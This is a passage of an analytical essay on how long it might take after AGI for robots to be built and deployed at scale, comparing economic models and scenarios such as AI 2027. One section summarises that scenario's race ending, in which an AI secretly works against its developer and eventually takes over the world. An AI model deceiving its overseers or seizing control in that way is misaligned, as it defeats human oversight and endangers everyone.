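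Those figures assume that a factory or power station starts work as soon as someone pays for it. With realistic construction times and investment, the first doubling takes four to five years, even if machines run around the clock. In a pessimistic case, with 30% of output invested and a one-year wait for new capacity, it takes just under seven years.

In the model, round-the-clock work yields more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds this broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's estimates. If their humanoid production reached ten million a year after three years and then stayed there, about 17.5 million robots would exist after four. In Part 5, Binder concludes that the shortage of robots and other machines would slow growth by several years, but not much longer. He adds that making millions of robots a year would take only a fraction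 of the industrial capacity now used to make cars.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks. With only 71 sectors, the model cannot represent a shortage of one part, such as reducers, within a much larger industry. It also assumes that a single planner directs all investment. Binder acknowledges that real investors may hesitate and that the first automated construction projects may be slow. But he points out that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would give it a head start.

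### Prototypes, repairs and customers

Lee expects a much longer wait. In his conversation with Cotra, he says it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Reaching 100 million in that time would require output to double roughly every one to two years from its 2025 level. That rate would be slow for humanoids but much faster than for robotic arms.

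Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. He accepted that manufacturing becomes predictable once it takes off, because costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time output doubles, but he questioned whether such a trend will start. He worries about repairs, and he thinks a simpler machine with a human helper may be cheaper than a humanoid for most jobs. He also cites Waymo, whose cars now work but which still needs years to expand its fleet and win regulators' approval.

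AgiBot, a large manufacturer, says that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It has an interest in stressing difficulties it has already overcome, but it also has more experience of building humanoids than almost anyone else.

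Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years includes time to make robots durable and cheap, so adding it to a separate estimate of the time needed to improve robot bodies would count some years twice. Unlike Binder, Lee does not assume that AGI helps with the work.

Brooks gives the longest estimates. In his August 2026 essay on technological time scales, he says software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, even though copies cost nothing to make. He says hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs more than 50 years of continuous deployment to reshape the world economy. One of his examples is the driverless car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. By mid-2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of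 the city's cars.

Much of that time was spent getting the cars to work at all, so it is poor evidence of how long production takes once a machine is ready. The same is true of an example Brooks gives in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, some of his own research that took thirty years to start becoming practical. His other main example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But Linux had to compete with software that already did the job adequately. A robot that could do a worker's job for a fraction of the wage would give employers a much stronger reason to switch.

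Brooks's argument is stronger about customers. He says that many businesses wait to see how a new product works for others, or do not want to change how they operate. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots factories could make, and Binder's planner puts every robot to work immediately. Neither allows for a building firm that has to reorganise its sites, or a hospital that waits five years to see how well the robots work in other hospitals. Such delays would matter less to robot makers and their suppliers, who could use robots in their own factories.

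The wait also depends on when capable robots arrive. If they arrived in 2030, and output had by then reached IDC's forecast of 510,000 a year, output would need only 4.3 more doublings to reach ten million a year. At nine months per doubling, that would take a little over three years. Binder suggests that if AGI takes until 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and a much larger industry could be making them. The manufacturing part of the lag would then be shorter, because companies would have done much of the expansion before AGI arrived.

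## AI-directed workers and robots that build robots

Before robots can replace manual workers, cognitive AGI could raise physical output by telling people what to do. Once robots can do the work themselves, they could also build more robots and the factories that make them. *The Industrial Explosion*, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, estimates that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output about tenfold, and that the number of robots could then double in about a year.

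### People who take instructions from AI

Each worker would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone. AI would follow the job in real time and give specific advice, so a newcomer laying pipe could learn that a joint was crooked before burying it. AI could also compare recordings from thousands of workers to find better ways of running a factory, and reschedule a large building project whenever one crew fell behind.

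Using AI to direct human workers requires only cognitive advances, so companies could start before robots are ready. Forethought expects the pace to depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt, and warns that higher productivity might come with less freedom for workers.

The tenfold estimate comes from multiplying three separate gains. The table compares them with more cautious figures that allow for weaknesses in the evidence.

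| Source of the gain | Forethought's estimate | More cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| More manual workers | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| **Combined** | **12 times, rounded to 10** | **About 2.5 times** |

The estimate for individual workers is based on studies of how much output varies between people. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. At three standard deviations, which about one worker in 740 would reach if output followed a bell curve, the figure is 1.6 times. In another study, it is 1.9 times. A twofold gain therefore requires AI to make ordinary workers as good as the best in several hundred. Some of those workers are fast because of their strength, stamina and practised hands, which advice can't supply. A safer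 figure is 1.5 times, the bottom of Forethought's range for the best workers. But even a twofold gain could be an underestimate if AI found methods that no worker uses today.

Forethought bases its estimate of the gain from better organisations on three papers that measure how much productivity varies between firms. Improving a firm by two standard deviations would make it 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Part 3 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests a much smaller gain. According to US labour statistics, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder cites research that attributes only about a third of the variation between plants to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects measurement error and things AI could not easily change, such as location and pricing.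 A third of 50% is about 17%, which would make the average plant roughly 1.2 times as productive. The estimates differ partly because a firm two standard deviations above the mean is more exceptional than one at the 90th percentile. The gain from better organisations also overlaps with the gain from better workers, since a firm may be productive partly because it has good workers.

Forethought gives no data for its doubling of the manual workforce. A doubling would require a country to have as many office workers as manual workers, and all of them to switch. If 30% of workers had office jobs, moving every one of them would make the manual workforce only 1.4 times as large, and some would surely retire or live on savings instead. Still, the incentive to switch could be strong. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers after AGI arrives, and thinks more people might crowd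 into factories while the boom lasts.

Extra workers also need equipment. The data behind Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* put average hours in American construction at 40 a week, so extra workers could use the same excavators for several more shifts. Power utilities already run their plant for the equivalent of 140 hours out of 168 a week, so more workers would not generate much more electricity. A tenfold rise in physical output would probably require far more electricity, steel and cement, and even in the fully automated economy of Part 2, energy output takes more than two years to double. A tenfold rise is therefore more plausible as a limit that an economy might approach after years of construction than as an immediate jump.

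Even a 2.5-fold increase in output would make the lag matter considerably less. More output could go into building robot factories, and recordings from workers' cameras could help train robot controllers. But AI direction raises output only once, because when everybody already works as well as they can, further growth requires more workers or better machines.

### What has to double

A network of mines, foundries, power stations and factories would reproduce itself, with many kinds of machine making parts for one another, but no single robot is likely to build a copy of itself. The robot doubling time is how long the network takes to double the stock of robots and everything needed to produce them.

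The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled in well under a year, but that is a poor guide to how fast robots could build more robots, because a tiny industry can buy its motors, steel and buildings from a much larger one. Once robot makers need more than existing industry can supply, mines and power stations have to grow too. By then, better technology may have made new factories cheaper to build.

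### How quickly factories can produce more factories

Forethought made two estimates of the initial doubling time. Both assume today's physical technology, with plenty of cheap AI to run it. One of them compares the value of factories and machines with what they produce:

Doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could, in principle, pay for another factory like itself in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time for that capital of about 2.1 years.

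Forethought printed both figures in billions, but they should be in trillions. Opportimes (2026), a business news site, reports Commerce Department data that put manufacturing value added at $2.65 trillion in 2022, and *U.S. Production*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. The capital figure is also plausible in trillions, since Binder puts all privately owned buildings and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. This error doesn't affect the ratio. A summary table in the note also inverts the formula, but the worked examples use it correctly.

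The formula leaves out compounding and wear. If new machines started making more machines immediately, capital would grow by 48% a year and double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. The two omissions nearly cancel out, so about two years is a reasonable starting point.

Wages make up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. The formula treats that money as available for reinvestment, but an automated factory would have to spend some of it on robots. Forethought thinks that running the factory day and night would more than make up for this. It then assumes that superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

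That last adjustment depends on the same evidence as the estimate for AI-directed workers. Forethought scaled it down from a sixfold gain, the product of the twofold gain for workers and the threefold gain for firms. If better management raised productivity by only 17%, the doubling time would still be about 1.8 years. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, although factories depend on power stations and other suppliers that need much more capital per dollar of output.

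### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

In the other estimate, humanoids as capable as people appear tomorrow at today's prices. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would run around the clock and be twice as productive per hour as the average person. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot priced at $100,000 would pay for its own construction in five months.

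But today's price covers only a small part of the cost of a factory, which its owner might recover over ten years. If robots are to double in one year, they have to pay for the new factories in that year. Suppose f is the share of a robot's price that pays for factories, and T is the doubling time in years. The robot has to earn enough to cover both its other costs and the faster repayment:

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + f × 10 ÷ T)

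T is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price, 1.6 years if they account for half, and only two years even if they account for all of it.

Building faster also costs more. A factory usually takes one to two years to build, so doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Forethought expects the extra cost to be small at a doubling time of two years, and estimates a doubling time of one to two years after allowing for both problems. It then suggests that AI could halve the cost of a robot by replacing the engineers and managers whose salaries are now part of the price. This lowers the estimate to about a year or less, although Forethought gives that figure less weight than the estimate from manufacturing data.

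The result depends heavily on how well the robots work. A robot at a third of the assumed speed would do only $80,000 of work a year and take 15 months to earn back its price, before any allowance for new factories. The 12,000-hour robot from the earlier cost examples would wear out after about 16 months of continuous work. The value of each robot's work would also fall as robots became common and competed with each other. A short payback time shows that investors would want robots, but not how fast the supply chain could grow.

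Forethought gives inconsistent estimates of the doubling time for robots, with "a few years" in the appendix that contains the calculations but on the order of a year in the main text. In the appendix, Forethought notes that growth should be faster because people would help the first robots and existing factories could switch to making them, and that stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The difference affects the lag because going from ten million robots to 100 million takes 3.3 doublings, which would take a little over three years at one year per doubling and ten years at three.

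### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

Binder obtained a similar figure from government accounts of what each industry buys and owns. His work is not fully independent, because he and a colleague suggested to Forethought that it compare capital with value added, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. But Binder's method includes the suppliers that the manufacturing estimate leaves out.

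Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together. Each industry's output has to supply materials to other industries, replace worn-out capital and provide new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the materials needed per dollar of output, D the replacements, B the stock of capital, and g the growth rate. With only one industry, g = (1 − A − D) ÷ B. If a dollar of annual output needed 50 cents of materials, 10 cents of replacements and $1 of capital, the economy would grow by 40% a year and double in about 1.7 years. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries.

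The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost to those above it. "Emergency" means every plant runs around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column is for plants that never stop.

| What the calculation includes | Current hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
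| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The headline result of his August 2026 essay is that such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months.

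Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because it also has to reproduce its buildings, machine tools and power stations. The essay argues that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. The figures in Part 1 show a larger effect. The doubling time at emergency hours rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, which is still fast, but the increase is large enough that robot makers' price targets clearly matter.

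Binder also ran a coarser version of the calculation, without labour costs, for 18 wealthy countries, and found broadly similar rates. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he asks how much faster the economy could grow if it stopped using production methods designed around expensive human workers. Companies would not need offices, for example, and could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods if labour were almost free. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton of steel. Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months, although he is unsure how far some of these savings could go.

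All these figures assume that the economy has already shifted towards making machines and that owners choose to reinvest. In Binder's transition model, the first doubling from today's economy takes about four to five years. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

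### Why later doublings might be faster

With fixed technology, the doubling time would stay the same. But manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Forethought reasons that if robots and their factories cost half as much to make, the same amount of work would produce twice as many, so the growth rate would double.

The key figure is how many times production must double before the cost halves. Published estimates for chemicals, energy and hardware range from one doubling to ten. One estimate for the whole economy is three doublings. Computer chips needed only about 0.2 doublings, but Forethought regards them as an outlier. The only figure for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide the raw data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five.

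The table applies that range to a stock of robots that initially doubles in one year. Ten doublings would make the stock about 1,000 times larger.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours |

The results in the table depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well for robots. The estimate of it for the whole economy is based on research spending rather than the quantity produced, so applying it to robots assumes that research grows at the same rate as the robot population.

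Delays in building factories would limit the acceleration. Binder describes a simple economy in which capital produces a fraction a of its own value each year, but new capital takes L years to start work. Its growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

If a is 0.8, the economy doubles in just over ten months with no delay and in 17 months with a one-year delay. If learning halves the cost of capital, a rises to 1.6. The doubling time then halves to five months with no delay, but falls only to 11 months with a one-year delay. For the 17-month doubling time to halve as well, the time needed to build things would have to shrink along with their cost.

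At the growth rates in Part 1, the delays are less serious. Companies pay for a factory gradually as they build it, so the average dollar is spent about half the construction time before the factory is finished. Binder thinks robot crews could finish factories in three to six months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at 1.5 years even if the average delay between spending and use is two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

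### How fast the doublings could become

Forethought uses living organisms to estimate an upper limit on how fast robot populations could double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to be a model for machines that can build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and move about, and their population could double in about a day. In warm conditions, they become adults in seven days and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rat populations take about six weeks to double. Forethought concludes that the fastest robot doublings might take days or weeks.

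The comparison is generous to robots in one way, because flies and rats grow by eating food that other organisms have made, whereas robots would have to start from ore. But animals did not evolve to minimise doubling times, so advanced machines might conceivably double faster. Forethought expects very small machines to double fastest, and describes a final stage in which nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of atoms, could make a wide range of objects.

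Robots might use up the available energy before they were doubling that fast. 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is about a billion times Forethought's upper limit of 100,000 humanoids built by 2025. Extrapolating the learning curves over that range gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. On the most optimistic assumptions it is less than a second, which suggests that the curves can't hold over such a large range.

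Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a check based on physics. A solar power system has to generate the energy used to build it before it can supply the energy for a copy. Binder estimates that a stripped-down system, designed to last only a year, could generate that much energy in about ten days. Allowing for factories and delays, the power supply could double in about ten days to a month. He thinks robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, might take longer. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doublings. These speeds have little bearing on the lag because they would require technology that does not exist yet, and robots would probably pass the deployment milestone long before reaching them.

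### Metals, oil and chips

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer ore, and copper is among the metals most affected. Average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger might have to use ore with 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, and its supply is effectively unlimited.

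Mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in its costs have little effect on growth. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that over the first several doublings the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal would rise about 1.5 times for iron and two to three times for copper and nickel. This would reduce annual growth only from 79% to about 77%.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Part 1 estimates that an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5 years at projected 2030 costs, and one running on nuclear power in 1.4 years. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough,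 so the solar figure is too optimistic. Binder expects that at today's costs an all-electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

Another reader argued that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck on growth, because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts this, since chips account for little of the capital in his model, but admits that he has not examined the question in detail and that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Even if chips are a small share of capital, a shortage of them could still limit growth. Older kinds of chip would be easier to produce in quantity, but robots would then need AI that could run on them.

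### Regulation and work that stays expensive

Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in another, and if the United States refused them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to prevent every other country from building an automated economy. This is good evidence that a permanent worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but weaker evidence that the delay would be short, because a permissive country would still need land, power and equipment from suppliers that other governments might restrict. The fastest estimates in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leave out regulatory delays.

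Binder also argues that a few years' delay in adopting AGI is negligible when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the year in which explosive growth begins, but those few years could be a large part of the lag after AGI arrives.

Some inputs might never get much cheaper. Forethought acknowledges that the acceleration it describes could stall if one essential kind of machine or building improved slowly and had no substitute. If a tenth of the cost of a new robot and its factory stayed fixed while everything else became free, growth could speed up at most tenfold, cutting a doubling time of one year to about five weeks.

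Human labour could be one of these inputs if robots cannot do every task. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If AI direction also made each person twice as productive, the limit would be 40-fold. Both figures assume that the freed workers could learn the remaining task and would move to where they were needed. AI instruction would help them learn it, but they would still have to travel to remote sites such as mines.

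## The lag in AI 2027, Situational Awareness and AI 2040

In three scenarios of rapid AI progress, capable robots follow soon after very capable AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail on this point. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research and designs ever more capable successors. The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that secretly works against it, and AI eventually takes over the world. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds a safer one.

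### The dates in AI 2027

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million new robots a month. The lag is 21 months from the superhuman coder, or 12 months from superintelligence.

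The event closest to cognitive AGI is probably in July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a model that is better than its typical employee. Counting from July gives a lag of 17 months. The other two starting points fit less well, because a superhuman coder might still be poor at most remote jobs and superintelligence goes far beyond what those jobs require.

*AI 2027*'s slowdown ending has even shorter lags. By February 2028, OpenBrain has an AI that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and superintelligence follows in April. In May, new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement. One of them can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed.

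| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Race: superhuman coder, March 2027 | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | 21 months |
| Race: AGI announced, July 2027 | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | 17 months |
| Race: superintelligence, December 2027 | A million robots a month, end of 2028 | 12 months |
| Slowdown: AI beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work, February 2028 | Robots as dexterous as people for most movements, May 2028 | 3 months |
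| Slowdown: AI beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work, February 2028 | A million robots a month, projected for mid-2028 | About 4 months |
| Slowdown: superintelligence, April 2028 | A million robots a month, projected for mid-2028 | About 2 months |

In AI 2027, robot production is expected to reach a million a month about six months earlier in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, mostly because governments let construction start sooner. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China announce special zones for robot factories in February 2028. In the race ending, the zones seem to appear around the middle of the year, after the AI has spent months winning officials' trust. In both endings, production takes roughly four to six months to reach a million a month once the zones exist. About half of the 12-month lag in the race ending therefore comes from waiting for governments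 to allow construction.

A million robots a month is a rate of production, so it doesn't show when robots will do much of the world's work. If output doubled over the following year, factories would build about 17 million robots in 2029. If each did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes for a humanoid that runs day and night, they would do the work of about 100 million people. That would meet the deployment threshold used earlier, a tenth of the work of a billion manual workers. The deployment lag would then be about two years from superintelligence. In the story, however, people realise by late 2029 that they are obsolete, which would require much faster growth or much more productive robots.

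### Car factories, special zones and workers with smartphones

OpenBrain starts with car factories. By early 2028 it is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy all the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They do not show how production gets from there to a million a month. At one robot per car, that would take every car factory in the country, but factories may be able to make more than one robot per car because a humanoid weighs far less.

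In the special economic zones, governments waive the usual permits and rules, and AI plans production centrally. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in for the high pay. The AI watches them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses and tells them where each part goes. It also phones every supplier to track deliveries. As in the previous section, AI directs human labour, but here the workers mostly build factories and robots. Most of the new capacity is used to add more capacity, and the rest to make weapons and consumer goods.

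Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet. If the connection fails, smaller AIs on board take over, which can manage most simple jobs. Engineers already split robot controllers in a similar way. The AIs still need physical experiments to design the robots, but fewer than human engineers would, because they have excellent simulators and a lot of data. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that by 2027 companies such as Tesla would have built large fleets of robots to supply that data. This looks too optimistic, since Tesla shipped few humanoids in 2025 and few Chinese humanoids do manual work.

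### Why it takes "a whole year"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the timing in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He expects superintelligence to learn to operate robots "incredibly fast", since by his definition it needs no more data than a person does, so he thinks making robots will be more of a bottleneck than controlling them. He accepts that people may keep some advantages over robots for a while, just as birds have the advantage over planes of being able to repair themselves.

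Kokotajlo and colleagues based the speed of production on American factories' switch from cars to aircraft in the Second World War, and assumed that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion about five times faster. To justify this multiplier, Kokotajlo argues that the best industrialists are much faster than good ones, so people can't be close to any natural limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he reasons, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That makes it four times as fast as the other industrialists, which he rounds up to "maybe" five.

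This is a weak basis for such an important number. It suggests that better management would help, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from management. Some tasks, such as letting concrete set or building and shipping machine tools, take time however well they are managed. If such tasks took up half of the wartime schedule, even perfect management could only double the speed. For a fivefold gain to be possible, they must have taken up no more than a fifth of the schedule. Better technology might shorten them, but that would be a separate argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They say they were very sceptical of this claim, and would otherwise have forecast much faster growth.

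The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that companies often fail to do things that are physically possible and profitable. AI companies, for example, don't do everything they could to get more computing power. Kokotajlo replied that governments would fear losing a war to a rival with a robot army, and that investors who had made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to pay for robots. He pointed out that the computing power AI companies use for training has roughly tripled each year without wartime mobilisation.

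Rodriguez then asked him how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would delay the robots. "Enormously," he said. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He thinks the wartime comparison already includes these delays, since wartime economies had regulations and reluctant people too. But wartime governments had unusual power to override objections, so the comparison includes only the delays that remain when a government badly wants something built. If voters opposed the factories, or no government felt threatened, the lag could be much longer.

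Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a more engaging style, discusses a related disagreement in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics of a sudden takeoff expect shortages of computing power to slow AI progress, and construction times and regulation to slow automation. If both obstacles are serious, AI and the economy improve each other gradually over decades. Alexander says *AI 2027* disputes the first obstacle, because smarter AI researchers can use their computing power more effectively. That would bring superintelligence sooner but wouldn't speed up factory construction, for which the scenario relies on the fivefold multiplier.

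### Twelve million robots a year

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is 12 million a year. In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could plausibly make 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would be very difficult. The *AI 2027* figure falls between these estimates, so it is not outlandish. But factories in the scenario reach it one year after superintelligence, whereas Denain and Rivière allow three years from a sudden jump in demand.

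Some of the difference comes from what counts as a robot. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* include self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, and many of them can't move around. Under a broad enough definition, the world passed this milestone long ago. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots and 16 million drones in 2025. If only robotic arms, quadrupeds and humanoids count, output was about 670,000 and would have to grow 18-fold to reach 12 million a year. The million-a-month figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the robots could replace a manual worker.

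The other big difference is that Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories. Suppose all 12 million robots were humanoids, and output started from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière's figures imply for the end of 2027. Output would have to grow 60-fold in a year, or double about every two months. American fighter production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate a 60-fold increase would take four years. It would take just under ten months if superintelligence made everything go five times faster, or two years if it only doubled the speed.

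The fivefold multiplier is therefore enough to explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. With a multiplier of one or two, the lag in *AI 2027* would be two to four years, much closer to Denain and Rivière's estimate.

Factory space is unlikely to be the main problem. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, so 16 plants with the same output could make 12 million robots a year. But converting a plant takes time. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, a smaller change than switching from cars to robots. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain begins buying car factories in February 2028, and the special economic zones are producing robots by May.

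Parts could be harder to find. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that robots and cars probably use similar components and materials. Many parts are similar, but the high-precision gears in a robot's joints are not, and they are scarce. Denain and Rivière estimate that building 12 million humanoids a year would take 24 times the current supply of these gears. A superintelligence might design robots that need fewer of them, and fixed or wheeled machines already need fewer. *AI 2027* doesn't mention the limited gear supply.

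### A factory's weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy in the zones would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. They expect it to grow faster than that at first, because it can buy materials and machines from the much larger human economy. Later it would outgrow what the human economy could sell it, but by then it would have its own mines and power stations.

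One of their arguments for this figure is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. They estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It would therefore produce its own weight in under five months.

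The calculation understates the doubling time. Most of those 1.5 million tons arrive as steel, glass and finished parts, and the calculation leaves out the mines, steel mills and other factories that produced them. Machine tools are also harder to make than cars, ton for ton. Forethought did a similar calculation in dollars for all of American manufacturing and got about two years, roughly five times as long. The weight comparison is useful mainly for showing that a doubling time of a year is not absurd.

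Other estimates of the doubling time are close to a year, but not all of them are independent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report and refer readers to it. Binder's calculation from government accounts also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, and it is better evidence because it includes the suppliers.

In *AI 2027*, economic growth speeds up about 30-fold within a few years. Today's economy doubles about every 20 years, so it would then double about every seven or eight months. Kokotajlo thinks an automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass does, and perhaps every few hours, as algae do. He presents these rates as an upper limit that robots might approach after many generations of improvement.

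### A few years at most in Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024), contains the same main ideas about robots as *AI 2027*, with fewer numbers. He considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated AI research to lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he expects superintelligence to solve robotics, as well as automate all cognitive work and set off explosive industrial growth.

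Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms. He used to think that robots would hold back AI's effects on the physical world, but now thinks that engineers are making good progress on the hardware. He thinks the remaining problem is a shortage of training data, which researchers will have to overcome by using simulation, synthetic data and models already trained on images. If people haven't done this before AGI arrives, he expects millions of automated AI researchers to do it.

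*Situational Awareness* expects factories to change in stages. People run them at first, then AI directs the human workers, and finally robots do everything. It allows that robots might add a few years' delay while AI solves the training problems, engineers test machines in the real world and factories build the first large batches. It doesn't expect a longer delay. If AGI arrived in 2027, a three-year delay would put capable robots in about 2030.

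Evidence since 2024 partly supports Aschenbrenner. General AI models can now do some simple handling tasks, which suggests that better algorithms solve much of the control problem. His view of the hardware looks less well supported, because some humanoids still overheat and robot hands are still poor. However, most industrial work may not need better hands.

Aschenbrenner thinks the economy could then grow by 30% a year or more, and might double several times a year. That range is very wide, since an economy growing by 30% a year takes about two years and eight months to double. He expects regulation and public resistance to slow growth in some places, but less so in military production, where countries would be afraid of falling behind. In *AI 2027*, an arms race is likewise the reason for building the zones.

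He also predicts a big industrial build-out before superintelligence arrives. Companies would spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power stations by the end of the decade, and American electricity production would grow by tens of percent. This could shorten the lag, because robot factories need electricity. It could also lengthen the lag if data centres took the electricians and construction workers that those factories needed.

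### Robots under a treaty in AI 2040

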